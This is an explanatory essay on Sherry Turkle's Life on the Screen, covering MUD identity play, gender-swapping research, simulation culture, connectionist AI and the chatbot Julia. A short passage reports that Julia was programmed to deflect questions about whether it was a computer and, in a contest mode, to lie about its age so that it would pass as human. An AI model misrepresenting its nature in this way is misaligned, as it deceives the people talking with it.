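# Sherry Turkle's Life on the Screen (1995): identity, MUDs and artificial intelligence

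## The book and its study of identity in online text worlds, 1984 to 1995

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and licensed clinical psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Life on the Screen: Identity in the Age of the Internet* in 1995. The book is about how people think about themselves once computers are part of their daily lives. Its main case studies are of players of MUDs (Multi-User Dungeons, or Multi-User Domains), text-based online worlds in which many people move, talk and build at the same time. Turkle argued that these players were learning to see the self as several things rather than one, and that for some of them this was healthy.

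Turkle studied psychoanalysis before she studied computers. She did graduate work in sociology and personality psychology at Harvard, according to a profile in Psychotherapy Networker. Her first book, *Psychoanalytic Politics* (1978), was about the sudden French enthusiasm for Freud after the uprising of May 1968. In Edge's *The Cyberanalyst* (1996), she said that work taught her a way to study ideas as they "hit the street", among people who had never read Freud. When she joined the MIT faculty in 1976, it struck her that computers were spreading ideas about the mind in much the same way.

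For *The Second Self*, published in 1984 and reissued with new notes as Turkle (2005), Turkle talked to children, college students, engineers, AI researchers, hackers and owners of personal computers. She found that computers made people think about what a mind is and what counts as alive, so she called the computer an "evocative object". Children had traditionally judged whether a thing was alive by whether it moved on its own, but those with computer toys asked whether the toy could think for itself, know things or cheat. Adults tended to grant the computer a sort of intelligence and then define what is special about people by what it lacked, such as feelings or a sense of "I". Turkle also found that people alone with a computer mostly used it to work on questions of control and mastery. By the late 1980s, more people were using computers to communicate with one another, which became a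 central theme of *Life on the Screen*.

*Life on the Screen* has three parts. The first covers people's growing habit of working with what is on the screen without looking for the mechanism beneath, which Turkle called the culture of simulation. The second covers artificial intelligence and artificial life. The third, according to SuperSummary's *Plot Summary*, presents MUDs as laboratories for making an identity.

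### What a MUD is

MUDs descend from Dungeons & Dragons, the 1970s role-playing game in which a "dungeon master" invents a world and the players invent characters to explore it. A MUD stores its world in a database on a networked computer. Players can connect from anywhere. Each names a character, chooses its gender and writes a description that others will read when they look at it. Players do everything else by typing commands. What a character says, or a gesture such as a smile, appears as text on the screens of everyone in the same "room", while a whisper reaches only one person. To walk somewhere, a player types a direction and gets a description of the next room. Newcomers to LambdaMOO, one of the largest MUDs, arrived in a dark coat closet and had to type "out" to reach the living room.

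In *Constructions and Reconstructions of Self in Virtual Reality* (1994), Turkle counted more than 300 such games and described two at length. TrekMUSE was set in the world of the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. It had over 1,000 players, some of whom spent up to 80 hours a week there exploring, fighting wars, falling in love and getting married. LambdaMOO had no plot, and players could add to its world by writing small programs. (A "MOO" is a MUD with a programming language of this kind.) An 11-year-old called Rachel built a condo there with jewelry boxes that carried her to other times and places, and invited her friends in to chat and order pizza. Other players built bots, programs that took part as characters.

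### The fieldwork

Turkle called her method ethnographic and clinical. She played the games, spent time with players online and off, and interviewed them face to face, alone and in groups. She wrote that some of her richest material came from weekly pizza parties for Boston-area players. The parties had no set agenda, and players usually talked about love, romance and what counts as real in a virtual place. Amy Bruckman, then a graduate student at MIT's Media Laboratory, worked with her through one intensive summer. The abstract of Turkle's *Parallel Lives*, a 1996 chapter on the same research, gives the number of people studied as more than 200, all from around Boston.

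Evidence like this is useful for showing how one person connects the game with the rest of life. One man told Turkle that he played passive characters because his mother had controlled the whole family and he had grown up determined never to let that happen again. A questionnaire would probably have missed this connection, since he had not noticed it himself until another player bossed his easygoing character around and he "went crazy".

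But interviews with 200 people from one city with many universities cannot show how common such experiences were. Some of those people liked MUDs enough to spend an evening a week discussing them. Interviews alone also cannot establish that a MUD changed someone's life, since there is no comparison with similar people who did not play. The accounts are also the players' own, given to a psychologist known for her interest in the self.

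### From role-playing to a multiple self

Turkle begins her argument away from the computer, with Julee, a 19-year-old who had dropped out of Yale. Her mother, a devout Catholic, had turned away from her after learning of Julee's abortion. In a weekend-long live role-playing game at Boston University, Julee got the part of a mother whose daughter was going to betray her. The two players talked for hours in an empty classroom, and Julee's character eventually gave up her loyalty to her team to save her daughter's life. Turkle compared this to what psychoanalysts call "working through", which means returning to a painful situation in a setting where one can look at it and do something new with it. In "acting out", by contrast, a person restages the old conflict and nothing changes.

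Julee's game ended with the weekend, but a MUD is always running, so playing it can become part of a person's ordinary day. Because players are anonymous, they need not answer in real life for what their characters do or whom they quarrel with. Their bodies are invisible, which lets a plain person find out how others treat a beautiful one. A player can also keep several characters going at once, each with its own temperament and friends. These four features together make a MUD what Bruckman had called an "identity workshop". Turkle's *Cyberspace and Identity* also points out that typing gives people time to edit themselves, which makes it easier for the shy to be outgoing.

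Turkle uses players like Doug, a Dartmouth College junior, to move from the idea of MUDs as workshops for identity to the idea of a multiple self. *Multiple Subjectivity and Virtual Community at the End of the Freudian Century* (Turkle, 1997), an essay she drew from the book, includes his case. Doug had four characters on three MUDs: a seductive woman, a cowboy type with cigarettes rolled in his T-shirt sleeve, a quiet rabbit named Carrot, and one on a MUD of furry animals that he would not discuss. Each ran in its own window on his screen, next to his schoolwork, and he described turning parts of his mind on and off as he switched windows. He called real life "just one more window". Turkle took the windows as a metaphor for a self that exists in several places at once and is the sum of its presence in all of them.

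She did not think this was an illness. She explained in *Interview with Sherry Turkle* (Davis and Turkle, 1999) that in multiple personality disorder, walls separate the parts, so a patient may open the closet in the morning and not know who bought some of the suits. But MUD players know about all their characters. Turkle borrowed from the psychoanalyst Philip Bromberg the idea that a healthy person has many self-states, moves easily among them and still feels like one person.

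Turkle thought Doug differed from an ordinary person with several roles. A woman who wakes as a lover, has breakfast as a mother and drives to work as a lawyer takes her roles in turn, whereas Doug has all of his open at once. Drew Whitworth, in a commentary on the book, replied that people online are also playing different roles in different settings. Someone who flirts more easily online is still the person doing the flirting. Whitworth's view seems stronger, because Turkle herself noted that a user attends to only one window at a time. Doug and the lawyer therefore differ mostly in how quickly they switch roles.

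A more modest version of her claim, about what people find easy to believe about the self, survives the objection. Turkle argues that Freud's theory spread because anyone could play with dreams and slips of the tongue, whatever the scientific evidence for it. MUDs gave people a similar way to play with the idea of a divided self. She had learned that idea as a student in Paris from Jacques Lacan and other theorists, but had found it too abstract to have much to do with her own life. Twenty years later, when she had several characters on several MUDs, she found it "uncannily concrete".

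### Robert and Peter

Turkle's claim that this kind of play can help people rests largely on two cases. One is Robert, a college freshman whose father had lost his job and disgraced the family through alcoholism. His parents had then moved to another part of the country, far from all his friends. For several months he played for more than 80 hours a week. Around the time a dormitory fire destroyed everything he owned, he was playing more than 120 hours a week and sleeping four hours a night, which left about 20 hours a week for anything else. By the end of the school year he had more or less stopped playing, and he had an apartment, a job as a salesman and a rock band.

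Turkle read those months as a "psychosocial moratorium", the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson's term for a period in which a young person can try things out without lasting consequences. Robert had handled a senior administrative post on his MUD responsibly, and he could decide there how much to tell anyone about his parents. Turkle's reading is humane and may well be correct, but Robert also said, more simply, that the game kept him too busy for his "suicidal thoughts" and kept him from drinking. That sounds more like distraction than working through his problems, and distraction may have been what he needed. He might also have recovered without the game, as the crisis passed.

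Peter's case fits the argument less well. The 1994 article describes him as a 23-year-old physics graduate student at the University of Massachusetts with a heart condition, one friend and almost no experience of the world outside the laboratory. He spent at least 40 hours a week on MUDs, mostly on one hosted in Germany. On that MUD he played Achilles, a romantic figure with an elegant room, and courted Winterlight, who was much sought after and one of only three female players. Turkle concluded that the computer was helping him develop a greater capacity for friendship and the confidence for intimacy.

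In the book this man is called Stewart. The pseudonym is new, but Irwin (1996), in *When the anoraks wear mink*, a *Times Higher Education* article about the book and its author, gives the rest of the story: a shy physics postgraduate in poor health who plays Achilles and marries Winterlight on a MUD, while 25 of the guests hold a real party in Germany and he stays in his student room. There can be little doubt that he is Peter. (The book does have a Peter, but he is someone else, a 28-year-old who met his online girlfriend in person and was disappointed.)

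The book reverses the earlier, hopeful verdict on Stewart. He behaves on the MUD in the same ways that spoil his friendships off it, and he has annoyed other players. He calls it "an addicting waste of time". The successes of his character Achilles have not made him more confident, and according to Irwin, Turkle reports that he still sees himself as withdrawn, unappealing and flawed. The hopeful case is now Gordon, who was overweight and unpopular at school. As a college student, he gave each new character some quality he wished he had, gradually took on these qualities himself, and became engaged to a woman he had met through a MUD.

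Turkle may have learned more about Stewart between the article and the book, or she may have reconsidered what she already knew. Either way, she drew opposite conclusions, about a year apart, from much the same story of a lonely man and his online courtship. To her credit, the book has the gloomier one. The change also shows a weakness in the distinction between working through and acting out, because an observer can apply it confidently only once it is clear whether the person's life got better. This makes the claim that MUDs help those who use them to work through their problems nearly true by definition, and the claim offers no way to tell beforehand who will benefit, as Gordon did, and who will not, like Stewart.

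### Gender-swapping

Turkle's main example of learning through play is playing a character of another gender. Men who played women were besieged with attention and unsolicited offers of help, and some male characters expected sexual favors in return for technical assistance. Women who played men noticed that the offers stopped, and some wondered whether the help had taught them to think they needed it. Players argued about this on the MUDs and in a public discussion group. *Gender Swapping on the Internet* (Bruckman, 1993) had already presented one such discussion and made the similar point that people on MUDs notice how gender shapes ordinary interactions. In Turkle's view, the players were learning from experience that people construct gender.

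Case, a 34-year-old industrial designer, is her fullest example. He played strong, sharp-tongued women whom he compared to Katharine Hepburn, because he felt that the same behavior from a man would make him a bully. If he told a client to take a $3,000 logo or leave it, he said, he would be a typical pushy businessman, but his wife would come across as "together" if she said the same thing. He told Turkle that the practice had made him better at negotiating and administration in real life. That benefit is plausible, but it is less clear that he learned much about being a woman. Many women would dispute the belief that women can be forceful without being penalized, and nothing in his account suggests that his play on the MUD tested it.

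### What other researchers found

Two surveys of MOO users by Lynne Roberts and Malcolm Parks indicate how many players did these things. The surveys were published in 1999 and reprinted in *Virtual Gender* (Green and Adam, 2001). Roberts and Parks chose characters at random from those who had recently logged on and wrote to their players. The first survey had 233 respondents from social MOOs, and the second had 202 from both social and role-playing MOOs. About 20 per cent of the characters contacted yielded a reply, but Roberts and Parks put the true response rate nearer 30 per cent, because some players had several characters and others were too young to take part.

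| Respondents in Roberts and Parks | Never switched gender | Switching now | Switched in the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social MOOs, first survey | 62% | 22.6% | 15.4% |
| Social MOOs, second survey | 58.3% | 19.1% | 22.6% |
| Role-playing MOOs, second survey | 43.3% | 40% | 16.7% |

Most people on social MOOs had never switched gender there, though a sizeable minority, around two in five, had tried it at some point. In the first survey, 60 per cent of those currently switching did so for a tenth of their online time or less. Parks said in the University of Washington's *Gender switching on the Internet isn't as common as believed* (2000) that some people try it and most then stop. The figures do not quite support him, as there were about as many current switchers as former ones.

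The reasons people gave only partly support Turkle. Current switchers most often said that it was part of a role-playing game. Those who had stopped most often cited curiosity about gender, which made up 34 per cent of the reasons they gave. Some had evidently learned what she said they would. One respondent stopped on realizing that female acquaintances "weren't joking about being frequently hit on by strangers". Switchers and non-switchers did not differ in shyness, extroversion or neuroticism, and MOO users as a group looked much like the general population. Julee, Robert and Stewart were all in some kind of trouble, and it would be a mistake to take them as typical players.

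Evidence on how many characters players kept comes from Diane Schiano, a psychologist at Interval Research who studied LambdaMOO. In *The First Noble Truth of CyberSpace*, Schiano (1997) complained that claims about the loss of a "singular self" rested on anecdotes and interviews with small samples. Her project added surveys, map-drawing tasks and system logs that recorded players' locations roughly every minute for two weeks at a time. Schiano and White published the main findings in 1998, with identity as one of four headings. According to the summary of Schiano's research in Indian Communities' *Gender swapping* (2019), most players kept only one character and felt some social pressure to have a single primary identity for which others could hold them accountable.

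Much of Turkle's argument is compatible with this. If a MUD helped Gordon, that remains true even if few other users were like him. Her claim that MUDs made an abstract idea about the self concrete requires a certain number of people to have the experience and talk about it, but she never said how many, which makes the claim hard to test. But she also wrote that on MUDs one "can be and usually is many", and Schiano's research counts against the "usually". An informal count in a note to Turkle's own 1994 article might have made her more cautious. Of about 50 users of Habitat, an early online world, only half experienced their online persona as a creature separate from themselves, and half of those thought that it behaved just as they did.

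The sociologist Lori Kendall, in *Hanging Out in the Virtual Pub*, raised a different objection, which did not depend on how many characters people played. From 1994 she spent time on BlueSky, a MUD whose regulars treated it as a neighborhood bar, and she also attended their in-person gatherings. She argued that Turkle relied too much on what players told her, did not distinguish enough between online settings, and made self-presentation look more like a free choice than it is. People had always presented themselves differently to different audiences, and Kendall was struck that they still described themselves as one continuous person.

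Many of BlueSky's regulars had known each other for years and had met face to face, so the anonymity on which Turkle's identity workshop depends was largely missing. This makes BlueSky an imperfect test of her view, but it lends some support to Kendall's complaint about settings, since some MUDs had anonymity and others lost it as people made friends. On one outing, a tour guide addressed a long-haired young man from the group as "ma'am" and a short-haired woman as "sir", and the regulars called the pair the "gender-ambiguous twins" from then on. Kendall observed that the joke played with the idea that gender is fluid, but worked only because everyone was sure which of the two was really the man.

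## The shift from calculation to simulation, and the new image of AI

The windows that Doug switched between had reached the mass market only in 1984, with Apple's Macintosh. Turkle claims that the Macintosh and its imitators changed what people expected to understand about a machine. In a 1997 essay for The American Prospect, she recalls that the professor in her first programming course, at Harvard in 1978, introduced the computer as a giant calculator. On this view, a person could take apart what happened inside a computer, however complicated it looked. Turkle calls this outlook the culture of calculation. It suited the personal computers of the 1970s and early 1980s, whose users had to type exact instructions and found this easier if they could program.

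Macintosh users worked by pointing at small pictures of documents and programs on a "desktop". In *What Are We Thinking About When We Are Thinking About Computers?*, an essay Turkle drew from the book, one user recalls having to "fiddle with things" to install a program under DOS, the text-command system of IBM's personal computers. To this user, the Macintosh looked finished by comparison and "told me to stay on the surface".

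The word "transparent" reversed its meaning in these years. In 1980, a computer was transparent if its user could look inside at the mechanism. Macintosh users called their machine transparent because they could see at once how to make it work, which was possible because Apple had hidden the mechanism.

Turkle calls the new attitude taking things at "interface value", a pun on "face value". People accept what a program shows and does without asking what produces it. She compares this to personal relationships, in which people deal with one another without knowing what is going on inside the other person. In the culture of simulation, she writes, "if a system performs for us, it has all the reality it needs". In a passage from the book included in Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet, she asks in what sense a screen desktop is less real than any other.

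Turkle calls the older outlook modernist and the newer one postmodernist. A modernist, in her sense, thinks understanding a thing means finding the parts and rules beneath its surface, as a mechanic does with an engine. A postmodernist thinks the search for something deeper is futile, and gets to know a thing by exploring its surface and seeing what happens.

The contrast concerns what each machine's design encouraged more than what most owners did. In a passage reproduced on the blog Concerned Netizen, Turkle grants that most buyers of an IBM personal computer would never have thought of opening it. One buyer told her they never wanted to look at the system's source code, the instructions its programmers had written, but loved knowing that it was "out there".

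Turkle's best evidence of a real change comes from Boston's Computer Museum, which in 1990 opened a computer large enough to walk through. Visitors could follow a keyboard command down through layers of software to the electrons on a chip. When the museum revised the exhibit in 1995, its director, Oliver Strimpel, who was in his forties, wanted to explain the layers better. His staff, mostly in their twenties, wanted to explain what a disk drive or a CD-ROM player does, and they prevailed. The new version kept the giant keyboard but dropped the explanation of an algorithm (a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem). Turkle reads this as one culture giving way to another. Another, simpler reason, which she also reports, is that the museum's own studies had found that many visitors walked through the first version without grasping the idea of layers.

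### Playing without knowing the rules

Turkle's main example of life at interface value is Tim, a 13-year-old who played SimLife, a game in which the player builds an ecosystem. When the screen displayed "Your orgot is being eaten up", she asked him what an orgot was. He did not know and said he didn't need to. From playing, he guessed that it was something like an organism. Turkle searched dictionaries and then found the word in a file that came with the game, which showed that Tim was more or less right. When his sea urchins later died out, he did not know why or how to find out, and he did not mind.

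Marcia, a tenth grader, was good at SimCity, a game in which the player runs a city. She recited her ten most useful rules, and the sixth was "Raising taxes always leads to riots." She had never programmed a computer and, according to Turkle, had no way of asking how someone might rewrite the game so that higher taxes led to social harmony. This is more worrying than Tim's orgot, because voters have to decide about taxes. But Marcia offered her rule as a rule of the game, and nothing in the essay shows that she believed it of real cities.

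Professors at MIT disagreed about whether computers helped their students understand science. One physicist said that a student with a computer could try thousands of curves on a set of data and develop a feeling for it, which nobody had done by hand because it was too much work. Victor Weisskopf, a former head of the physics department, liked to tell colleagues who brought him printouts that the computer understood the answer but he didn't think they did. Turkle thinks both sides are right, because simulations teach people to think about complicated systems in motion but also get them used to handling systems whose assumptions they have never seen.

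### Two kinds of AI

Turkle saw a similar change in artificial intelligence. She had already argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Psychoanalysis* (Turkle, 1988) that there were essentially two AIs. In rule-based AI, which she usually calls information processing, programmers write down symbols and instructions for handling them. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, from the late 1950s, worked this way. So did the later "expert systems", for which programmers questioned a specialist, in medical diagnosis for instance, and turned the answers into rules. A programmer can explain why such a program did something by pointing to the rule.

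In emergent AI, programmers set up many simple parts and let intelligent behavior arise from their interaction. Rules are then what an observer infers from watching the machine. Turkle illustrates this with a thousand bad weather forecasters, each using a different unreliable method. Always following the forecaster with the best record fails if that forecaster goes insane. The perceptron, a pattern-recognition machine of the late 1950s, instead takes a vote and gives more weight to forecasters who have been right before. Losing a few voters then does little harm, much as minor damage to a brain seldom stops it working altogether.

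Rule-based AI dominated the field through the 1970s. The emergent kind came back in the 1980s under the name of connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple units and changes the strength of the connections between them as the network learns. By 1988 it had become a main subject of debate, as Papert (1988), Turkle's colleague at MIT, observed in *One AI or Many?*

The smallest possible example is one artificial neuron learning the logical function OR, an exercise that Bunescu (2021) sets in the lecture notes *ICTS 4156*. The neuron receives two inputs, each 0 or 1. It should output 1 if at least one input is 1, and otherwise 0. It has three adjustable numbers: a weight for each input, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and a bias, *b*, which counts whatever the inputs are. It computes

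*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

and outputs 1 if the total is above zero.

All three numbers start at zero. The trainer presents the four possible pairs of inputs in order (0,0; 0,1; 1,0; 1,1) and then goes round again. A right answer changes nothing. If the neuron outputs 0 when it should output 1, the trainer adds 1 to the bias and to the weight of each input that was on. If it outputs 1 when it should output 0, the trainer subtracts 1 from the same numbers. The neuron makes four mistakes before it gets everything right:

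| Round | Inputs | Total | Output | Right answer | *b*, *w*₁, *w*₂ after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 1 |

With the last set of numbers, the totals for the four pairs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the neuron outputs 0 for the first pair and 1 for the rest. Course notes from Brown University credit Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert with the general result that this kind of training always succeeds if a straight line can separate the cases that should give 1 from those that should give 0. If the four pairs are the corners of a square, a line can separate the corner 0,0 from the other three. No line can separate the cases for "one or the other but not both", so a single neuron cannot learn that function, though a network with more layers can. Today's language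 models are also networks whose weights change in training, but they have billions of weights and a more elaborate method of correcting them.

Nobody programmed the definition of OR into the neuron. Still, Turkle goes a little too far when she writes that perceptrons "are not programmed", since somebody had to write the procedure for correcting mistakes. Her category is also loose. It includes Minsky's theory of the mind as a society of very simple agents, and even object-oriented programming, a way of organizing ordinary software. Her example of the latter is a simulated post office line in which each customer moves up when the person ahead does. That is an explicit rule, and nothing in the program learns. These things mostly share an image of many small agents whose interactions produce something that none of them could produce alone, and that image matters more to Turkle's argument about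 the public than the engineering does.

### The romantic reaction and the Trojan horse

Most people in the early 1980s knew AI only in its rule-based form. They rejected the suggestion that the mind was a program, saying that people learn, grow and feel rather than follow rules. Turkle calls this the romantic reaction.

Turkle found it among children too. Merlin, an electronic toy of the period, played tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, but its makers had programmed it to make occasional mistakes. A seven-year-old who tried to repeat a friend's winning trick got only a draw, called Merlin a cheater and threw it into the sand. His friends argued over whether it could cheat without knowing it was cheating, and Jenny, who was six, said that "knowing is part of cheating".

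Children had once explained what was special about people by comparing them with pets, which cannot talk or reason. Once the computer became the nearest neighbor, reason no longer set people apart, and children, like adults, chose feeling instead. In *They Are Our Future* (1996), an extract from the book, a 12-year-old called David predicts that when computers are as smart as people, people will still run the restaurants, taste the food, love their families and go to church. (Turkle's 2004 article has a 10-year-old saying almost the same thing in slightly different words, so it is safer not to treat her quotations as exact transcripts.)

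Turkle argued that emergent AI got around this defense. She wrote that some ideas "require a Trojan horse for their appropriation". People who disliked being compared to a rule-following machine had less to object to when researchers described machines that learned, had something like neurons and contained inner agents with conflicting opinions. The description matched the common experience of hearing several voices in one's own head. The philosopher John Searle had held that human thought was the product of a human brain, whatever a computer might do. Turkle thought this was harder to maintain once scientists were using the same connectionist models for brains and machines. The romantic machines might therefore persuade people that they themselves were machines, as critics had feared the rational ones would.

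Turkle's argument here, like her argument about MUDs and the divided self, is about what people find believable, and it is only half convincing. The romantic reaction claimed that people are not bound by rules and that they feel. A network that learns partly answers the first claim but not the second, since the neuron in the table feels no more than a pocket calculator does. Turkle herself had doubts about this. In Elon University's excerpts from the same chapter, she writes that rule-based AI had left feeling cut off from thought, and that emergent AI "may try to integrate it but leave it diminished".

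Children in the 1990s seem to have given up only some of the distinctions between people and computers. In the 1920s, the psychologist Jean Piaget had found that children used movement to judge whether something was conscious as well as whether it was alive. The children Turkle met separated the two questions. They took a computer's talking, singing and arithmetic as signs of consciousness, but said that to be alive it would need to breathe, have blood, be born or have "real skin". Adults were less willing to call any existing program conscious, but the idea of a conscious machine no longer shocked them. They too held that machines lacked what comes with having a body and a family.

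Games and robots that imitated living things made the children less sure what counted as alive. Holly, who was 11, watched small robots find their way through a maze and compared them to Pinocchio, who was alive as a puppet before he was a real boy. She decided they were "sort of alive". Robbie, aged 10, thought her SimLife creatures were a little alive, and would be more so if they could escape through her modem to America Online. Another 11-year-old rejected the idea, saying that although the game listed mothers and fathers for the creatures, "it's just numbers". Some children held several of these theories at once. Turkle saw this as the same habit of moving between alternatives that she had seen in MUD players. Children may also do this when adults ask them a question that has no settled answer.

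### Two objections

Turkle's tone has led some readers to think she approves of all this. Transparency Now's *Sherry Turkle* argues that her philosophy leads to political apathy, in which people stop asking how simulations manipulate them and just enjoy them. This is unfair in places. In one of the sentences it uses against her, about knowing the world by exploring surfaces, Turkle is reporting what "postmodern theorists argue". It also uses Stewart as its example of the life she recommends, though she judged that his time on MUDs had done him little good. But the charge is understandable, because she often explains a view so sympathetically that it is hard to tell whether she holds it.

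Her essay for The American Prospect is a better guide to her position. She rejects both "simulation resignation", accepting simulations on their own terms as Tim did, and "simulation denial", the attitude of physicists who refused to engage with them. Governments already make policy with computer models that few people understand. When the sociologist Paul Starr worked on policy in Washington, colleagues told him he had to use the official models even if they were wrong. Turkle wants schools to teach students to question a simulation as they would a written text, by asking who made it, for what purpose and on what assumptions. She also wants simulations that let users see and challenge those assumptions. In Turkle's view, Marcia should learn enough to build a simple simulation herself, but need not study her computer's circuits.

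This is a sensible program and a modernist one, since it has people look beneath the surface again. Turkle accepted that it was modernist when Ochert (1999) interviewed her for *Taking things at interface value*. She said she was neither nostalgic for modernism nor celebrating postmodernism, and that the two should remain in tension.

The blog Concerned Netizen (2024) makes a more technical complaint. It argues that computers' workings are hidden because companies refuse to release their source code, not because computers are opaque by nature, and that free software such as GNU/Linux lets anyone read all of its code. It also corrects a mistake that Turkle let pass. One user loved knowing that the source code was "out there" in the public domain, but Microsoft kept its code to itself. IBM's machines were easier to tinker with than the Macintosh, but they were never open in the way that user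 imagined.

The complaint is right about the history, and it makes the triumph of the opaque screen look less inevitable than it does in the book. It does less damage to Turkle's account of users, because Tim had not looked for the definition of "orgot" even though it was in a file on his computer. The complaint also applies better to desktops than to emergent AI. Anyone can see from three numbers why the neuron computes OR, but if a company published all the billions of numbers in a language model, readers would still struggle to say why it gave a particular answer. Turkle noticed this early, writing in the book that emergent AI was "more opaque" than rule-based AI to anyone looking for a mechanism, yet easier to grasp as a picture, according to Elon University's record of the passage.

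### What Turkle gave up in 2004

In 1988 Turkle had also hoped that emergent AI would help psychoanalysis. Object relations theory, a school of psychoanalysis, holds that people take in versions of their parents and others, and that these inner figures love, attack and protect within the mind. Critics asked how such a figure, which is only a thought, could itself think. If it had a mind, that mind would need explaining too, and so on without end. Turkle pointed out that computer scientists routinely define things in terms of themselves, as when they define *x* to the power *n* as *x* to the power *n* − 1, multiplied by *x*. She suggested that analysts might take courage from this, just as psychologists had felt free to study memory again once engineers were building machines that had it.

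The comparison has a gap. The definition of a power works because it stops at *x* to the power 1, which is just *x*. Minsky's agents could provide such a stopping point because each is too simple to need a mind, but the inner figures of the psychoanalyst Melanie Klein could not, since they can be greedy or envious.

Turkle later dropped the idea, though not for this reason. In *Whither Psychoanalysis in Computer Culture?* (2004), she wrote that psychoanalysis was newly relevant to computing because of people's attachments to actual objects, including robot pets and dolls, and not because of structural analogies such as those with connectionism, as she had once believed. The same article complicates the Trojan horse argument. She reported that more and more people were answering her questions about computers by talking about psychiatric drugs. Someone who had come to see the mind as a biochemical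 machine because of Prozac could easily come to see it as a computer without connectionism.

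## Julia and people's willingness to talk with programs

Most of the people Turkle discusses in her argument about emergent AI had only heard descriptions of such machines. On MUDs they dealt with programs directly, though these were the older kind of AI. Julia, the best known of the bots, ran on rules its programmer had written by hand. Players still thanked it, flirted with it and missed it when it was away. Turkle took the way they talked about bots as an early sign of how people would treat machines that pass for human.

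### The Turing test and ELIZA

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the usual standard for passing as human in 1950. He began with a game, described in *Who are you?* (2026), in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a woman and a man who is impersonating her, and tries to tell which is which. In the version now called the Turing test, a computer does the impersonating, and it passes if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the human.

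Turing reasoned that people show their intelligence by how they converse, so a machine that converses just as well must also count as intelligent. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, points out that this makes passing the test sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, since an intelligent machine might fail. Turing also predicted that by 2000 the average interrogator would identify the machine correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes, but he did not set this as the pass mark.

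In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, presented his program ELIZA in *A Computer Program for the Study of Natural Language Communication*. The user typed statements on a typewriter connected to the computer and received replies on the same machine. In its best-known version, ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects back what the patient has said. It looked for a keyword and answered with a stock phrase or with the user's own words turned around, so a complaint about one's mother might bring a request to hear more about the family. Weizenbaum was surprised that some of his students wanted to confide in the program even though they knew how simple it was. The tendency to credit such a program with more understanding than it has is now called the ELIZA effect.

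### What Julia did and how it worked

Michael Mauldin, of the Center for Machine Translation at Carnegie Mellon University, put Julia on the network on January 8, 1990. The fullest account of the program is *What's An Agent, Anyway?* (1993), by Leonard Foner of MIT's Media Laboratory. Julia ran on a workstation in Pittsburgh and connected to a MUD just as a human player would. (Turkle's 1994 article seems to place it on LambdaMOO, but Foner met it on MUDs of another type, called TinyMUDs.)

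Julia spent most of its time walking from room to room and making a map. When a player asked the way somewhere, it listed the exits to take. On a MUD called Time Traveller, Julia had visited 1,605 rooms when Foner asked, and it was holding 144 messages from friends of 98 players who had been offline. It could report where it had last seen someone and repeat things it had heard them say, which it called gossip. It also gave small amounts of the game's money to players who needed it. Foner was new to MUDs and relied on Julia so heavily that he once stayed away from Time Traveller because it was offline.

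Julia was also programmed to follow some social conventions. It seldom spoke unless someone addressed it, and it answered a whisper with a whisper. If a player attacked it, it ignored that player for days, or until it received about a hundred pennies. Much of its code recognized and deflected sexual advances, because the program had a woman's name in a place full of young men.

Julia's method was hardly more complicated than ELIZA's. Mauldin kept the code private because he was entering Julia in competitions, but he released the code of a simpler bot, Colin, and told Foner that the two were 85 per cent the same. The program looked for certain strings of letters, with anything in between, and did not analyze grammar.

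Robyn Kozierok, a graduate student in Foner's group, once typed "julia, are you a computer?" The program compared this with a list of patterns in which an asterisk stands for any run of characters, or for none. The first pattern, `*are*you*robot*`, failed because the question does not contain "robot". The next four failed because they required "a bot", "an ai", "autom" or "machine". The sixth, `*are*you*computer*`, matched. A match with any of the 24 patterns Foner prints in this group made the program pick an evasive reply, more or less at random, from a small stock. Kozierok got "Julia is offended by Robyn's suggestion."

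Mauldin was skilled at guessing what people would say and sorting it into useful groups, but the method still made mistakes that no person would make. A player who asked "Are you going to fix your computer?" would have matched the same pattern as Kozierok. When Foner offered Julia cake with glass shards, it thanked him and said it adored cake. When nothing matched, it might ask the player to repeat the message because it had "scrolled off my screen", or start talking about ice hockey and the Pittsburgh Penguins.

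Julia kept track of the last exchange or two. When Kozierok asked how it was feeling, it answered "Terrible." She then asked only "why, julia?" and it said that it had PMS. An ordinary keyword program would have found no usable keyword in that second question.

### The Loebner contests

*CHATTERBOTS, TINYMUDS, and the Turing Test* (Mauldin, 1994) describes Julia's design and its entries in the first three competitions for the Loebner Prize. Hugh Loebner, a theater equipment manufacturer, had offered $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test, and a smaller prize each year for the best entry in an easier version, in which each program had to converse on only one topic. Julia's topic was small talk in 1991 and hockey in 1992. It lost all three contests to Joseph Weintraub's entries.

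Details given by Shieber, who was a referee at the 1991 contest, show that no judge took Julia for a person that year. Ten judges talked for about seven minutes each with six programs and two people. They mistook a program for a person in eight of the 60 conversations with programs. Five of the mistakes concerned Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", so nonsense seemed in character. Two concerned a program that discussed relationship problems, and one a simulated seven-year-old.

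Part of the trouble was that Julia was built to be useful. When a judge asked how old it was, it truthfully answered one year and ten months. Mauldin then added a "contest mode" in which, among other changes, the program claimed to be 19 years older.

### Barry and Lara

Julia did better with people who were not looking for a machine. Turkle discusses two of them in *Life on the Screen*, but she collected neither story herself. Mauldin supplied the log of one player, whom he renamed Barry, and left out about half of the conversation, including the more indecent proposals. Foner published the log and interviewed the other player, Lara.

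Barry, a 21-year-old college senior in St. Louis, spent 13 days in July 1992 trying to seduce Julia. On July 9 he invited it to his room, and it asked him to repeat himself. On July 14 he asked how it had answered so fast, and it replied "So?" By July 19 its speed was making him angry. He demanded an explanation in capital letters, and Julia apologized that its map didn't seem to work, which was evidently its answer to requests for directions.

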